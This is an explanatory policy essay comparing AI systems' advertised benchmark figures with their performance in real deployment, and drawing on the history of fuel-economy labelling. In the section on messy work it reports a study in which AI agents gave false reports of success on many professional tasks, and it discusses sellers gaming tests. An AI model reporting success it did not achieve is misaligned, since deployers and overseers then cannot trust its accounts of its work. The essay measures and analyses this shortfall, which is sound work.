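# Disclosing Effective Rather Than Advertised AI Performance to Deployers

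## What separates an AI system's advertised performance from its effective performance?

Organisations often choose between AI systems using published numbers, such as a score on a standard test, the longest document the system can take in, or the speed of its replies. Sellers tend to obtain these numbers under favourable conditions, and the same system may be less accurate or slower in daily work. Buyers of cars and household appliances have long had a similar problem, which governments addressed with compulsory tests and labels. It is an open policy question whether AI developers should also have to report performance under realistic conditions, measured in a standard way. The answer depends largely on what causes the gap between advertised and effective performance.

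Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic's documentation put the first version's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a patient who has the condition a higher score than one who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from the independent studies, which covered 922,754 patients. Results at the eleven sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

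Epic is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others. The hospitals are deployers, which use the system in their own work or services. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 is a headline figure, the performance number a seller advertises, whatever conditions produced it. The 0.65 is a fair estimate of effective performance, which is how well the system performs under the loads and settings in which people actually use it. It is only an estimate because outside researchers also make choices, such as what counts as a case of sepsis.

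For a language model, the headline figure is most often a benchmark score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability of interest. In one well-known benchmark, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task and metric don't settle how to word the instructions, how many attempts to allow or which tools the model may use. A test procedure is the set of written rules for preparing a product, running a test and computing the result. Such rules are new for AI, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

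Developers often publish their results in a model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA lists performance in different deployment environments as information that belongs in a card, so cards can report effective performance. But the agency found that cards vary so much in breadth and depth that buyers struggle to compare models.

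### Measuring the shortfall

The simplest measure of the gap is a ratio:

relative shortfall = 1 − (effective performance ÷ headline figure)

Suppose a developer declares a success rate of 90 percent and a deployer observes 72 percent. Dividing 72 by 90 gives 0.8, so the shortfall is 20 percent. That sounds tolerable. But errors have gone from 10 in every 100 tasks to 28, nearly three times as many, and errors are what the deployer pays for, since a person has to find each one and put it right. From a headline of 50 percent, the same 20 percent shortfall would only take errors from 50 to 60. The ratio therefore needs the error count beside it, above all when the headline figure is close to 100. (Where a lower number is better, as with response time, the ratio works once you turn the time into a speed. A system that takes two seconds instead of an advertised one delivers half the speed, a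 shortfall of 50 percent.)

The formula also doesn't account for guessing, which often scores well above zero. In April 2025 the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC, accused a company called Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, when independent testing on general-purpose content showed 53 percent. The formula gives a shortfall of 46 percent. But a coin toss would get about half the answers right if human and AI texts came in equal numbers. Workado therefore advertised accuracy 48 points above chance and the detector achieved 3, so about 94 percent of the advertised skill was missing. The same correction raises the sepsis model's shortfall from 14–22 percent to 42–55 percent, depending on which end of Epic's range one starts from.

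Both numbers in the ratio are also estimates. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 90 percent has a margin of error of about six points. If the system then scores 86 percent on 100 of a deployer's own tasks, the deployer has little evidence that effective performance is lower than advertised. Developers and researchers often omit these margins. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16 percent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

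### Where the gap comes from

An AI system can perform worse in practice than advertised because the test does not represent the use, the seller games the test, or the deployer sets the system up badly. These causes call for different remedies, and much confused argument about AI benchmarks comes from failing to distinguish them.

Unrepresentative tests are common. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and 27 percent drew at least partly on material chosen for convenience. One example they give is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, where the numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A good score on its questions wouldn't predict how well a model performs on harder arithmetic. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of benchmarks include realistic simulators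 or field-like conditions. Sometimes the problem is who took part in the test. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a face-recognition service meant for checking residents' identities online. The vendor had run a test on 214 people. Its own report called the group "too small", and the ministry did not challenge it.

A headline figure can be accurate and still not reflect effective performance, because of the metric it uses. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, about as good as or better than Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. But AUROC doesn't measure what share of alarms are correct. With the alarm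 set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. At one of the four systems, about 18 in every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis, and the alarm caught 11 of them. It also went off for 4 percent of the other 982, which makes 39 false alarms.

Testing AI systems on a representative load, meaning a set of tasks and conditions that match real use in type and proportion, would remedy the gap between advertised and effective performance.

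Gaming needs a separate remedy, because a seller can game even a realistic test. A developer might tune a system to the known questions, or run a dozen benchmarks and advertise the best three. Altering the product or the test set-up so that the product does better in the test than in use is called circumvention, and the most notorious cases involve car makers. AI test scores can also be inflated by accident. Bean and colleagues point out that reused test questions are more likely to end up in training data. A model may then score well because it was trained on the questions, even if nobody meant to cheat. Using questions that the developer has never seen would help against both deliberate and accidental inflation, but deliberate gaming also calls for independent testers and penalties.

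Poor set-up can also lower performance, as the second sepsis model shows. It produces a risk score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers the alarm. To catch 60 percent of cases, the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues would have needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. A hospital that needed 14 but copied a neighbour's 37 would miss many more patients than the developer's figures suggested, even if the software was identical and the advertised figures were accurate. A developer can fairly say that this isn't its fault, though it could publish the settings behind its figures and warn buyers how much the right setting varies. Deployers are responsible for the rest, and *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from Europe's medical imaging informatics society, advises hospitals to test AI tools on local data, independent of the development data,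 before relying on the claimed performance.

All of these look alike to a deployer that expected 90 and got 72, but a few checks can tell them apart. If the deployer reruns the developer's test as published and can't reproduce the headline figure, either the figure is unsound or the deployer's set-up differs from the developer's. If the figure holds on the published questions but drops on new ones of the same kind, the model has probably been over-fitted to the test. If it holds on new questions too but drops on the deployer's own work, the test is probably unrepresentative of that work. Deployers can run these checks only if the developer publishes its test procedure in enough detail for somebody else to follow.

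### What buyers can see before they buy

Economists have a standard account of markets in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains it using used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of p, so nobody will pay p. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is again worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer. Eventually no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

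The AI market has not collapsed. Buyers can run trials and compare notes, and sellers have reputations to lose. But the milder version of the argument still seems right. A developer that publishes an honest score of 72 beside a rival's flattering 90 will lose sales unless buyers can see that the two scores measure different things. Akerlof counted this loss of legitimate business among the costs of dishonesty, along with the harm to the cheated buyer.

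*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this argument. Over ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which stood for how well it would generalise. With no information, participants relied on AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them the accuracy score alone helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but the benefit shrank once lemons dominated the pool. Full information didn't guarantee good choices either, since participants who saw both scores still handed over only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. However, the participants were individuals in a simulated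 market, and a hospital's purchasing department may well behave differently.

Some advertised error rates are too low for almost any buyer to check, even one with a purchasing department that can run tests. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals documentation software with an advertised "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is something the system made up. In 2024, Texas's attorney general called the company's error metrics likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. To confirm such a rate with 95 percent confidence, a hospital would have to check roughly 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations.

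A seller may not know its product's effective performance. According to the FTC's complaint, as CyberScoop reported it, Workado "did not build, train or finetune" the model in its detector, which came from a public repository. Someone else had trained that model only on academic writing, and so was better placed to know its limits than Workado, which made the claim to customers.

### The comparison with fuel and energy labels

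A hospital can't measure a sepsis model's performance from a brochure, just as a car buyer can't measure fuel consumption in the showroom. Fuel consumption depends on the driver and the road as well as the car, and the manufacturer, who knows most about it, profits from a flattering number. Regulators responded with a fixed test procedure and a declared value, which the manufacturer formally reports and regulators can hold it to. Fuel and energy labels are a more instructive precedent for AI disclosures than the nutrition labels NTIA compares them with, because an AI system's performance varies with use, as a car's does, whereas the sugar in a biscuit is the same whoever eats it. Fuel and energy labels also have decades of revision and cheating behind them.

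The test behind such a label can be too generous and still be useful, provided it is equally generous to every product. A buyer who only wants the more fuel-efficient of two cars can still pick correctly if both cars' fuel economy is overstated by 20 percent. AI headline figures are not reliably overstated by the same amount. Epic reported a score of 0.89 for its end-of-life care model and 0.80 for its model that predicts patients' deterioration. In the outside studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, the first scored 0.76 and the second 0.79, which reverses the order. These models do different jobs, and no hospital would buy one in place of the other, but they show how much the gap between advertised and measured performance can vary even within a single company's products.

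The comparison with a car's fuel economy is imperfect. A car has one main job, and regulators can describe a typical journey, but a general-purpose AI model may draft letters in one office and check invoices in another. As Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) explains, developers rarely test such models with a specific task in mind. They test for abstract skills like "reasoning" and assume that these will carry over, though valid tests of abstract skills are much harder to design than a test of one definite job. No single figure could summarize such a model's performance, but a figure for each of several common uses might be possible.

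AI systems also change after sale, and old versions can remain in use after their successors arrive. Wong and colleagues cite Epic's count that, in August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second sepsis model and more than 100 still had the first, which has a much poorer record. A published result can soon overstate or understate current performance. Patel and colleagues note that the accuracy of clinical models can drift over time. When Ontario's auditor reported in 2026 on errors in AI scribes, which write up doctors' conversations with patients, the consultant Will Falk objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests had covered scribes from 2024 and that better ones had since appeared. A developer can rerun an automated benchmark after each update far more easily than a car maker can retest a fleet in the laboratory.

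## How far do AI systems fall short of their headline figures in ordinary use?

Epic's sepsis model does one job, so a single pair of numbers describes its shortfall. A general-purpose language model has several headline figures, and its performance can fall short of each for different reasons. Some of the gaps are large, but in a few cases performance exceeds the headline figure, because a deployer that sets a system up well can get better results than the system achieved on the benchmark.

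### Long inputs

Language models read text as tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, including its instructions and the conversation so far. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens and the window of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol at 1.05 million, so the whole novel fits.

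A context window only limits how much text a model can take in, so a model may accept a whole novel and still answer questions about it badly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that finding a fact, combining many facts and reasoning through several steps can each break down at a different length. Sometimes a service also fails on inputs within its stated limit. The experiments in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) stopped at 220,000 tokens with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which has a stated window of 400,000, because the service kept returning errors at 320,000.

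A more useful figure is the effective context length, the longest input at which a model still performs above a stated threshold. The idea owes much to the benchmark in *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Developers had mostly tested long inputs by hiding one odd sentence in a long set of essays and asking the model to find it (the "needle in a haystack" test), which models had learned to do almost perfectly. *RULER* added harder tasks, such as following a chain of variables scattered through the text or naming its most common words. It tested 17 models on 13 tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The threshold was the score of a small model, Llama2-7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. All 17 models advertised a context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half beat the threshold at that length.

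Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. With a threshold of 85, a model whose score falls from 97 to 86 as its inputs grow counts as fully effective throughout, while one that scores a steady 84 has no effective length. A deployer already satisfied with a model's work on short documents might prefer to know the length at which the model has lost, say, a tenth of its accuracy.

RULER's texts were artificial. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real documents instead, and tested 46 models on 1,500 questions in English and Chinese at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. MiniMax-Text-01, with a claimed window of 4 million tokens, scored 45 out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.1, with a window of 128,000, scored 66, even though the researchers had to cut the middle out of any document too long for it. That gap may partly reflect general ability, since a weak model would do badly on short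 documents too, so the scores by length are better evidence. Most models got worse as the documents grew, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

Performance on long inputs also depends on the type of question. The leading models in LongBench Pro scored 7 to 11 points lower when a question needed evidence from throughout the document instead of from one passage. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but all got much worse as the tasks became harder. One model can therefore have several effective context lengths, depending on the task.

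Researchers disagree about why long inputs cause trouble. The obvious explanation is that the model fails to find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by taking short problems and separating the facts from the question with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays. They also asked the models to recite the original problem word for word. At the longest setting, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24 percent. Accuracy also dropped when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the padding so that the model couldn't attend to it. (Larger models held up better. With blank padding, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks.)

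Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, published in November, argues that the real culprit is what the extra text contains. A language model divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in front of it, roughly as follows:

share of attention on the evidence = e^s ÷ (e^s + sum of e^sⱼ over all other tokens)

Here s is the model's internal score for the evidence and each sⱼ is its score for another token. If the evidence contributes 100 to the total and 10,000 irrelevant tokens contribute 0.001 each, the evidence receives 100/110 of the attention, or 91 percent. Adding a single statement that resembles the evidence closely enough to contribute another 100 lowers that share to 48 percent, a much larger drop than all the irrelevant tokens caused.

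Liu's measurements fit this account. A small model had to look up a code number in up to 32,000 tokens of text. With neutral filler, it was right at least 96 percent of the time. When the filler was made of similar statements, some of which gave a different number for the same item, it was right only 11 to 21 percent of the time at lengths of 8,000 tokens and up. Liu also found that masking the filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it, so the masking in the earlier study may have disrupted the models. Liu's retrieval tests used very small models and one artificial task. Competition from similar statements seems to explain failures to find information, but length may still hurt reasoning, since Liu too found that blank padding lowered exam scores.

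A law firm's folder with nine drafts of the same contract is full of near-copies that contradict each other. The firm would learn very little about how a model will handle that folder from a test padded with unrelated essays.

Long-input tests can also understate what a model can do, because they usually feed in the entire text at once, which nobody has to do at work. Belcak and colleagues stored the text as files and let the model open only the parts it needed. Across seven long-input benchmarks, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher this way. The change for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40. Some of Opus's gain may come from inputs that exceeded its 200,000-token window, but GPT 5.6 Sol has a window five times as large and gained almost as much. Du and colleagues simply had the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation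 alone. On mathematics problems padded to about 26,000 tokens, this raised a small Mistral model's score from 35.5 to 66.7.

### Repeated attempts

A benchmark usually reports the share of tasks a system got right, either in one run or averaged over a few. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Two measures describe this. pass@k is the chance that a system succeeds on at least one of k attempts at the same task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

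pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At a 90 percent success rate on every task, the chance of eight straight successes is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. However, the average success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k, because it doesn't show how the failures are spread. Each of these three hypothetical systems has an average success rate of 90 percent:

| How the failures are spread | pass@8 | pass^8 |
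|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90 percent of the time | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80 percent of the time | nearly 100% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally likely to fail. A system advertised at 90 percent could therefore have anywhere from a 43 to a 90 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task. The system in the last row is the easiest to work with because the deployer can learn which tasks not to give it.

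Finding out which case applies requires running the same tasks repeatedly. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, five runs form ten possible pairs. If four of the runs succeed, six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60 percent. The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

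The right measure depends on the work. A programmer with thorough automatic checks can run a system several times and keep the version that passes, so pass@k fairly describes what the programmer gets. A company that lets a system issue refunds unsupervised needs pass^k.

An AI system's performance in ordinary use can fall far short of its headline figure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents, which are systems that work through a task in steps using tools, on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop-computer tasks. One agent, built on GPT-5, completed about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but completed only about 36 percent in all ten (pass^10). An advertisement could truthfully quote the first figure.

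A model's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios, and its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. The model passed 15 scenarios in every run and 16 in only some, so it passed about 97 percent at least once (pass@5) and about 47 percent all five times (pass^5).

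Newer and stronger models have the same problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five sets of runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Of the 180 recorded passes, 68 did not hold up over five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figure was 21 of 43. On a second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, recorded failures turned into better results often enough to cancel the losses, so the averages barely changed. Those averages were sound, but a deployer could not use them to predict whether a particular task would work the next time.

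*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that reliability has improved less than accuracy as models have become more capable. The study ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a lot, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of a model's own confidence, rose moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. Consistency was measured as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so it is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency, perhaps partly because they fail the same tasks every time.

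Sediqin and colleagues found more encouraging signs on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-6.1 Sol varied less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5. But the samples are too small to be sure, and Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5 on the other benchmark.

Reducing a model's randomness does not reliably make its results more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reduced it wherever the model supported doing so and still got different results from run to run. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried it on three small agents, two became more reliable and one became less reliable.

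Reliability figures also need wide margins of error. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks, and its results varied between runs on 25 percent of them. When they repeated 50 of those tasks with the same settings, results varied on 46 percent. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace where each model ran a business ten times, differences between runs of the same model made up 35 percent of the variation in scores. Averaging ten runs cuts that part of the variation to a tenth. A developer that had to declare a pass^k figure would therefore need more than five runs.

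### Serving conditions

Developers run their benchmarks on servers they choose, but deployers often get the model from somewhere else. If the model's weights (its learned numbers) are public, any cloud company can host it under the same name, using the company's own software and hardware.

In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on several hosting services. The programmer Simon Willison described the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. On a mathematics competition test, the model scored 93 percent on the best hosts, 80 percent on Microsoft's Azure and 37 percent on a service called CompactifAI. Azure had been running old software that ignored the setting for high reasoning effort, so every customer got the medium setting. Microsoft corrected this after the results came out. CompactifAI sells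 compressed versions of models, which probably explains its low score.

Hosts compress models to save memory, most often by storing each weight with less precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16. Accuracy often drops only slightly, but a deployer can't tell from a model's name whether or how much the host has compressed it, and the developer's benchmark scores may come from the full-precision version. A host can also offer a shorter context window than the developer advertises.

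Deployers who buy directly from the developer still face the risk. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers for several weeks. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different context window, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Benchmark scores from launch day couldn't have shown this later drop in quality.

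Speed depends on how many people are using the servers. A host processes many customers' requests together because that gets more total work out of an expensive chip, but each customer waits longer. For example, a server might produce 100 tokens a second for one user and 2,000 a second in total for fifty. The host can advertise either number, but each user gets only 40 when fifty people are using it. Standard speed tests such as MLPerf specify conditions like these, but sellers don't have to quote their results.

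Long inputs slow models down. To generate each token, a model reads stored data on all the earlier ones, so longer inputs take more memory and leave room for fewer simultaneous users. Belcak and colleagues found that raising the maximum context from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens cut the total output of servers running open-weight models by a factor of 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Prices often don't reflect this, since many hosts charge the same per token whatever the length. On a small desktop machine with one user, the delay between tokens roughly doubled for several models at the longest inputs.

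The load on an AI system can change its answers as well as its speed. The order in which a computer adds numbers slightly affects how it rounds them, and that order depends on how many other requests are being processed. Rabanser and colleagues list this as one reason a model can give different answers to the same question even with its randomness switched off.

### Effort

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and the user or developer sets how much. More reasoning usually means better scores, longer waits and higher bills. If a headline figure was obtained at the highest setting, a deployer who keeps a lower default will therefore usually get worse performance.

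Chen and colleagues tested the same models on LongBench Pro with reasoning on and off. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 69.9 with reasoning and 56.1 without, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.8 and 51.7. A deployer that bought Claude based on the higher score and left reasoning off would see a shortfall of 20 percent. The higher scores also cost more to get, because developers normally charge for reasoning tokens like any others. The models could write up to 1,000 tokens per answer without reasoning, but with it the limit rose to 32,000 for models with large context windows and 8,000 for the rest.

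The benefit of reasoning varies with the task. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 15 points on the easiest questions but only 4 on the hardest. A deployer also can't add the ability to a model that wasn't trained to reason. When the researchers instructed Llama-3.1-405B to think step by step, its score rose by 0.6 points, and the smallest Llama models got worse.

A seller can also raise a score by allowing many attempts. The GPT-5 agent on OSWorld solved about 58 percent of tasks in a single run and 78 percent at least once in ten runs. Suppose a run costs a dollar. Running 100 tasks once costs $100 and solves 58. Running each task ten times costs $1,000 and solves 78, so the 20 extra tasks cost $45 apiece, and someone still has to work out which of the ten attempts succeeded. That would be well worth the price for some work, but a deployer can only judge if the number of attempts and the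 cost appear beside the score.

It seems right to treat each setting as a separate product, as PredicateLongBench does by listing GPT 5.4 with high reasoning and GPT 5.4 with no reasoning as two entries. Public leaderboards are often less strict about settings. The Terminal-Bench runs that Sediqin and colleagues analysed came from a leaderboard where entrants chose their own settings and supporting software, so a difference between two entries may have little to do with the models.

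Spending more doesn't always improve performance, either. During a long task, an agent normally keeps its entire history and pays to reread it at each step. Belcak and colleagues had agents regularly replace the history with a short summary, a technique called compaction. Over six benchmarks, this changed GPT 5.6 Sol's scores by between −3.3 and +4.4 points and, by their estimate, made the work 2.4 to 5 times cheaper to serve. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the best of four compaction settings raised its score from 84.4 to 88.8 percent, though choosing the best of four afterwards slightly inflates the result. The standard set-up here was more expensive and, if anything, slightly worse. However, a summary can leave something out. *Lost in Context Compaction* is about systems that drop a user's side constraints in this way. Such a constraint might be an instruction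 from the start of the job to leave certain files alone. A benchmark that only checks whether the main task got done could miss the omission.

### Messy work

Benchmark tasks come with written instructions and a fixed scoring method. Ordinary work often has neither, which can raise or lower a system's performance.

AI agents fail more often when instructions are unclear. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld tasks to state what the marking program would check. The GPT-5 agent's success rate rose from 58 to 68 percent, and the share of tasks it completed three times out of three rose from 45 to 58 percent. The original benchmark therefore understated what the agent could do for someone who explains exactly what they want. When a simulated user gave specific feedback after each failure and allowed up to five retries, the success rate of an agent based on the Kimi model rose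 from 51 to 73 percent. Real users would probably get a smaller gain, because the simulated user could see how the task would be marked, and real users sometimes don't know what they want until they are shown the wrong thing.

Small changes in a system's surroundings can lower its performance. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every time fell from 61 to 56 percent. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Such rewording is to be expected in ordinary use, because customers don't all phrase their requests the way a benchmark does.

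Benchmarks differ most from office work in how failures are caught. A program catches them on a benchmark, but at work the first report a deployer gets is usually the system's own, which can be wrong. Sediqin and colleagues compared agents' final messages with what had actually happened on 97 professional tasks. They confirmed false reports of success on 17 tasks for Claude Opus 5, 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They don't infer that the agents knew the reports were false, but someone has to check the work either way.

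Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. τ-bench, a popular benchmark of customer-service work, originally had 50 airline tasks, and 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose substantially across the models they tested. A developer that published its score on the full set would have understated its product's accuracy.

Even correct marking can be too lenient, because passing automatic tests is easier than satisfying an expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source software to review AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human contributor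 would, so the result is better evidence about the test than about what a programmer working with a current agent could achieve.

Field trials test more directly whether a system helps its users, which is what deployers care about. In a METR trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. The models they used already did well on coding benchmarks, and neither those scores nor the developers' own experience had shown the slowdown.

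That result no longer describes current tools. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer models. Developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4 percent less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had withheld from the study tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI likely saves the most time on those tasks.

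## How were fuel-economy tests designed, and why did they have to be revised?

New cars in the United States have had fuel-economy labels since the late 1970s, so regulators have had almost fifty years to compare official figures with what drivers get. They found the figures too high in the early 1980s and again in the 2000s. Europe replaced its test in 2017 and has since required a fuel meter in every new car with an engine, which makes it possible to compare the new test's results with actual fuel use. Some of the tests' faults were there from the start, while others appeared because cars and driving changed and the tests didn't.

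### The city and highway tests

The American label gives miles per gallon (mpg) for city driving and for highway driving. To measure these, a technician runs the car through a fixed schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. Engineers developed the city schedule in the mid-1960s, before the label existed, to measure exhaust pollution, not fuel economy. It was meant to represent commuting in Los Angeles, and covers about 11 miles at an average of 21 mph, with some idling, one cold start and one warm start. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a highway schedule of about 10 miles, meant to represent a mix of interstate and rural roads. On this schedule the car averages just under 50 mph, never goes above 60 and never idles.

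EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006), the rule that later overhauled the label, describes what these tests left out. Both took place at about 75°F with the air conditioning off, though Americans drove only about 20 percent of their miles at between 70 and 80°F. The highway test dated from when the national speed limit was 55 mph, but by 2006 about 28 percent of miles were driven at over 60 mph. Neither test accelerated the car by more than 3.3 mph per second, because the rollers of the day couldn't handle more. People accelerated harder than that even in the 1970s, so this fault came from the equipment, not from a change in driving. Many AI benchmarks are similarly biased towards tasks that a program can mark.

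EPA made its first correction after collecting fuel data from cars on the road and finding that the label overstated the mileage drivers were getting. In 1984 it introduced a flat deduction of 10 percent from city results and 22 percent from highway results, starting with the 1985 model year. A car that scored 30 mpg on the city test and 40 mpg on the highway test would then have been labeled 27 and 31.

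The flat deduction cost almost nothing because it required no new tests, and it brought the average label closer to the average driver's experience. But it couldn't change how any two cars ranked, so labels still overstated the fuel economy of cars that lost much more than others outside the laboratory. Hybrids were the clearest case. A hybrid saves fuel by switching off its engine when it isn't needed, but many hybrids of the time kept the engine running when the driver used the heater in cold weather. Hybrids also recover energy from braking, which works less well when the driver brakes hard. The old tests included neither cold weather nor hard braking. A rule telling all AI developers to take 20 percent off their benchmark scores would have the same weakness.

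### Five tests instead of two

By 2006 EPA already had better tests, which it had developed to control pollution. Manufacturers had often designed their emission controls around the conditions of the city test, so cars polluted more in ordinary driving. After Congress intervened in 1990, EPA added a cold-weather test in 1992, then a fast-driving test and an air-conditioning test in 1996. In 2005 Congress told the agency to make the fuel-economy label reflect these conditions too, and EPA decided to combine all five tests.

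| Test | What it represents | Average speed (mph) | Top speed (mph) | Fastest acceleration (mph per second) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Stop-and-go urban driving | 21 | 58 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| Highway | Rural driving | 48 | 60 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| High speed | Fast, aggressive driving | 48 | 80 | 8.5 | 75°F |
| Air conditioning | Hot weather, air conditioner on | 22 | 55 | 5.1 | 95°F |
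| Cold | City driving in winter | 21 | 58 | 3.3 | 20°F |

The label still has one city and one highway figure, but each now draws on all five tests. EPA weights the results by how often their conditions occur in real city or highway driving. It has to average fuel used per mile, because averaging miles per gallon gives the wrong result. Suppose a car gets 30 mpg in mild weather and 20 mpg in the cold, and a fifth of its miles are in the cold. Over 100 miles it uses 80/30 + 20/20 = 3.67 gallons. That is 27.3 mpg, whereas a weighted average of the two mpg figures gives 28.

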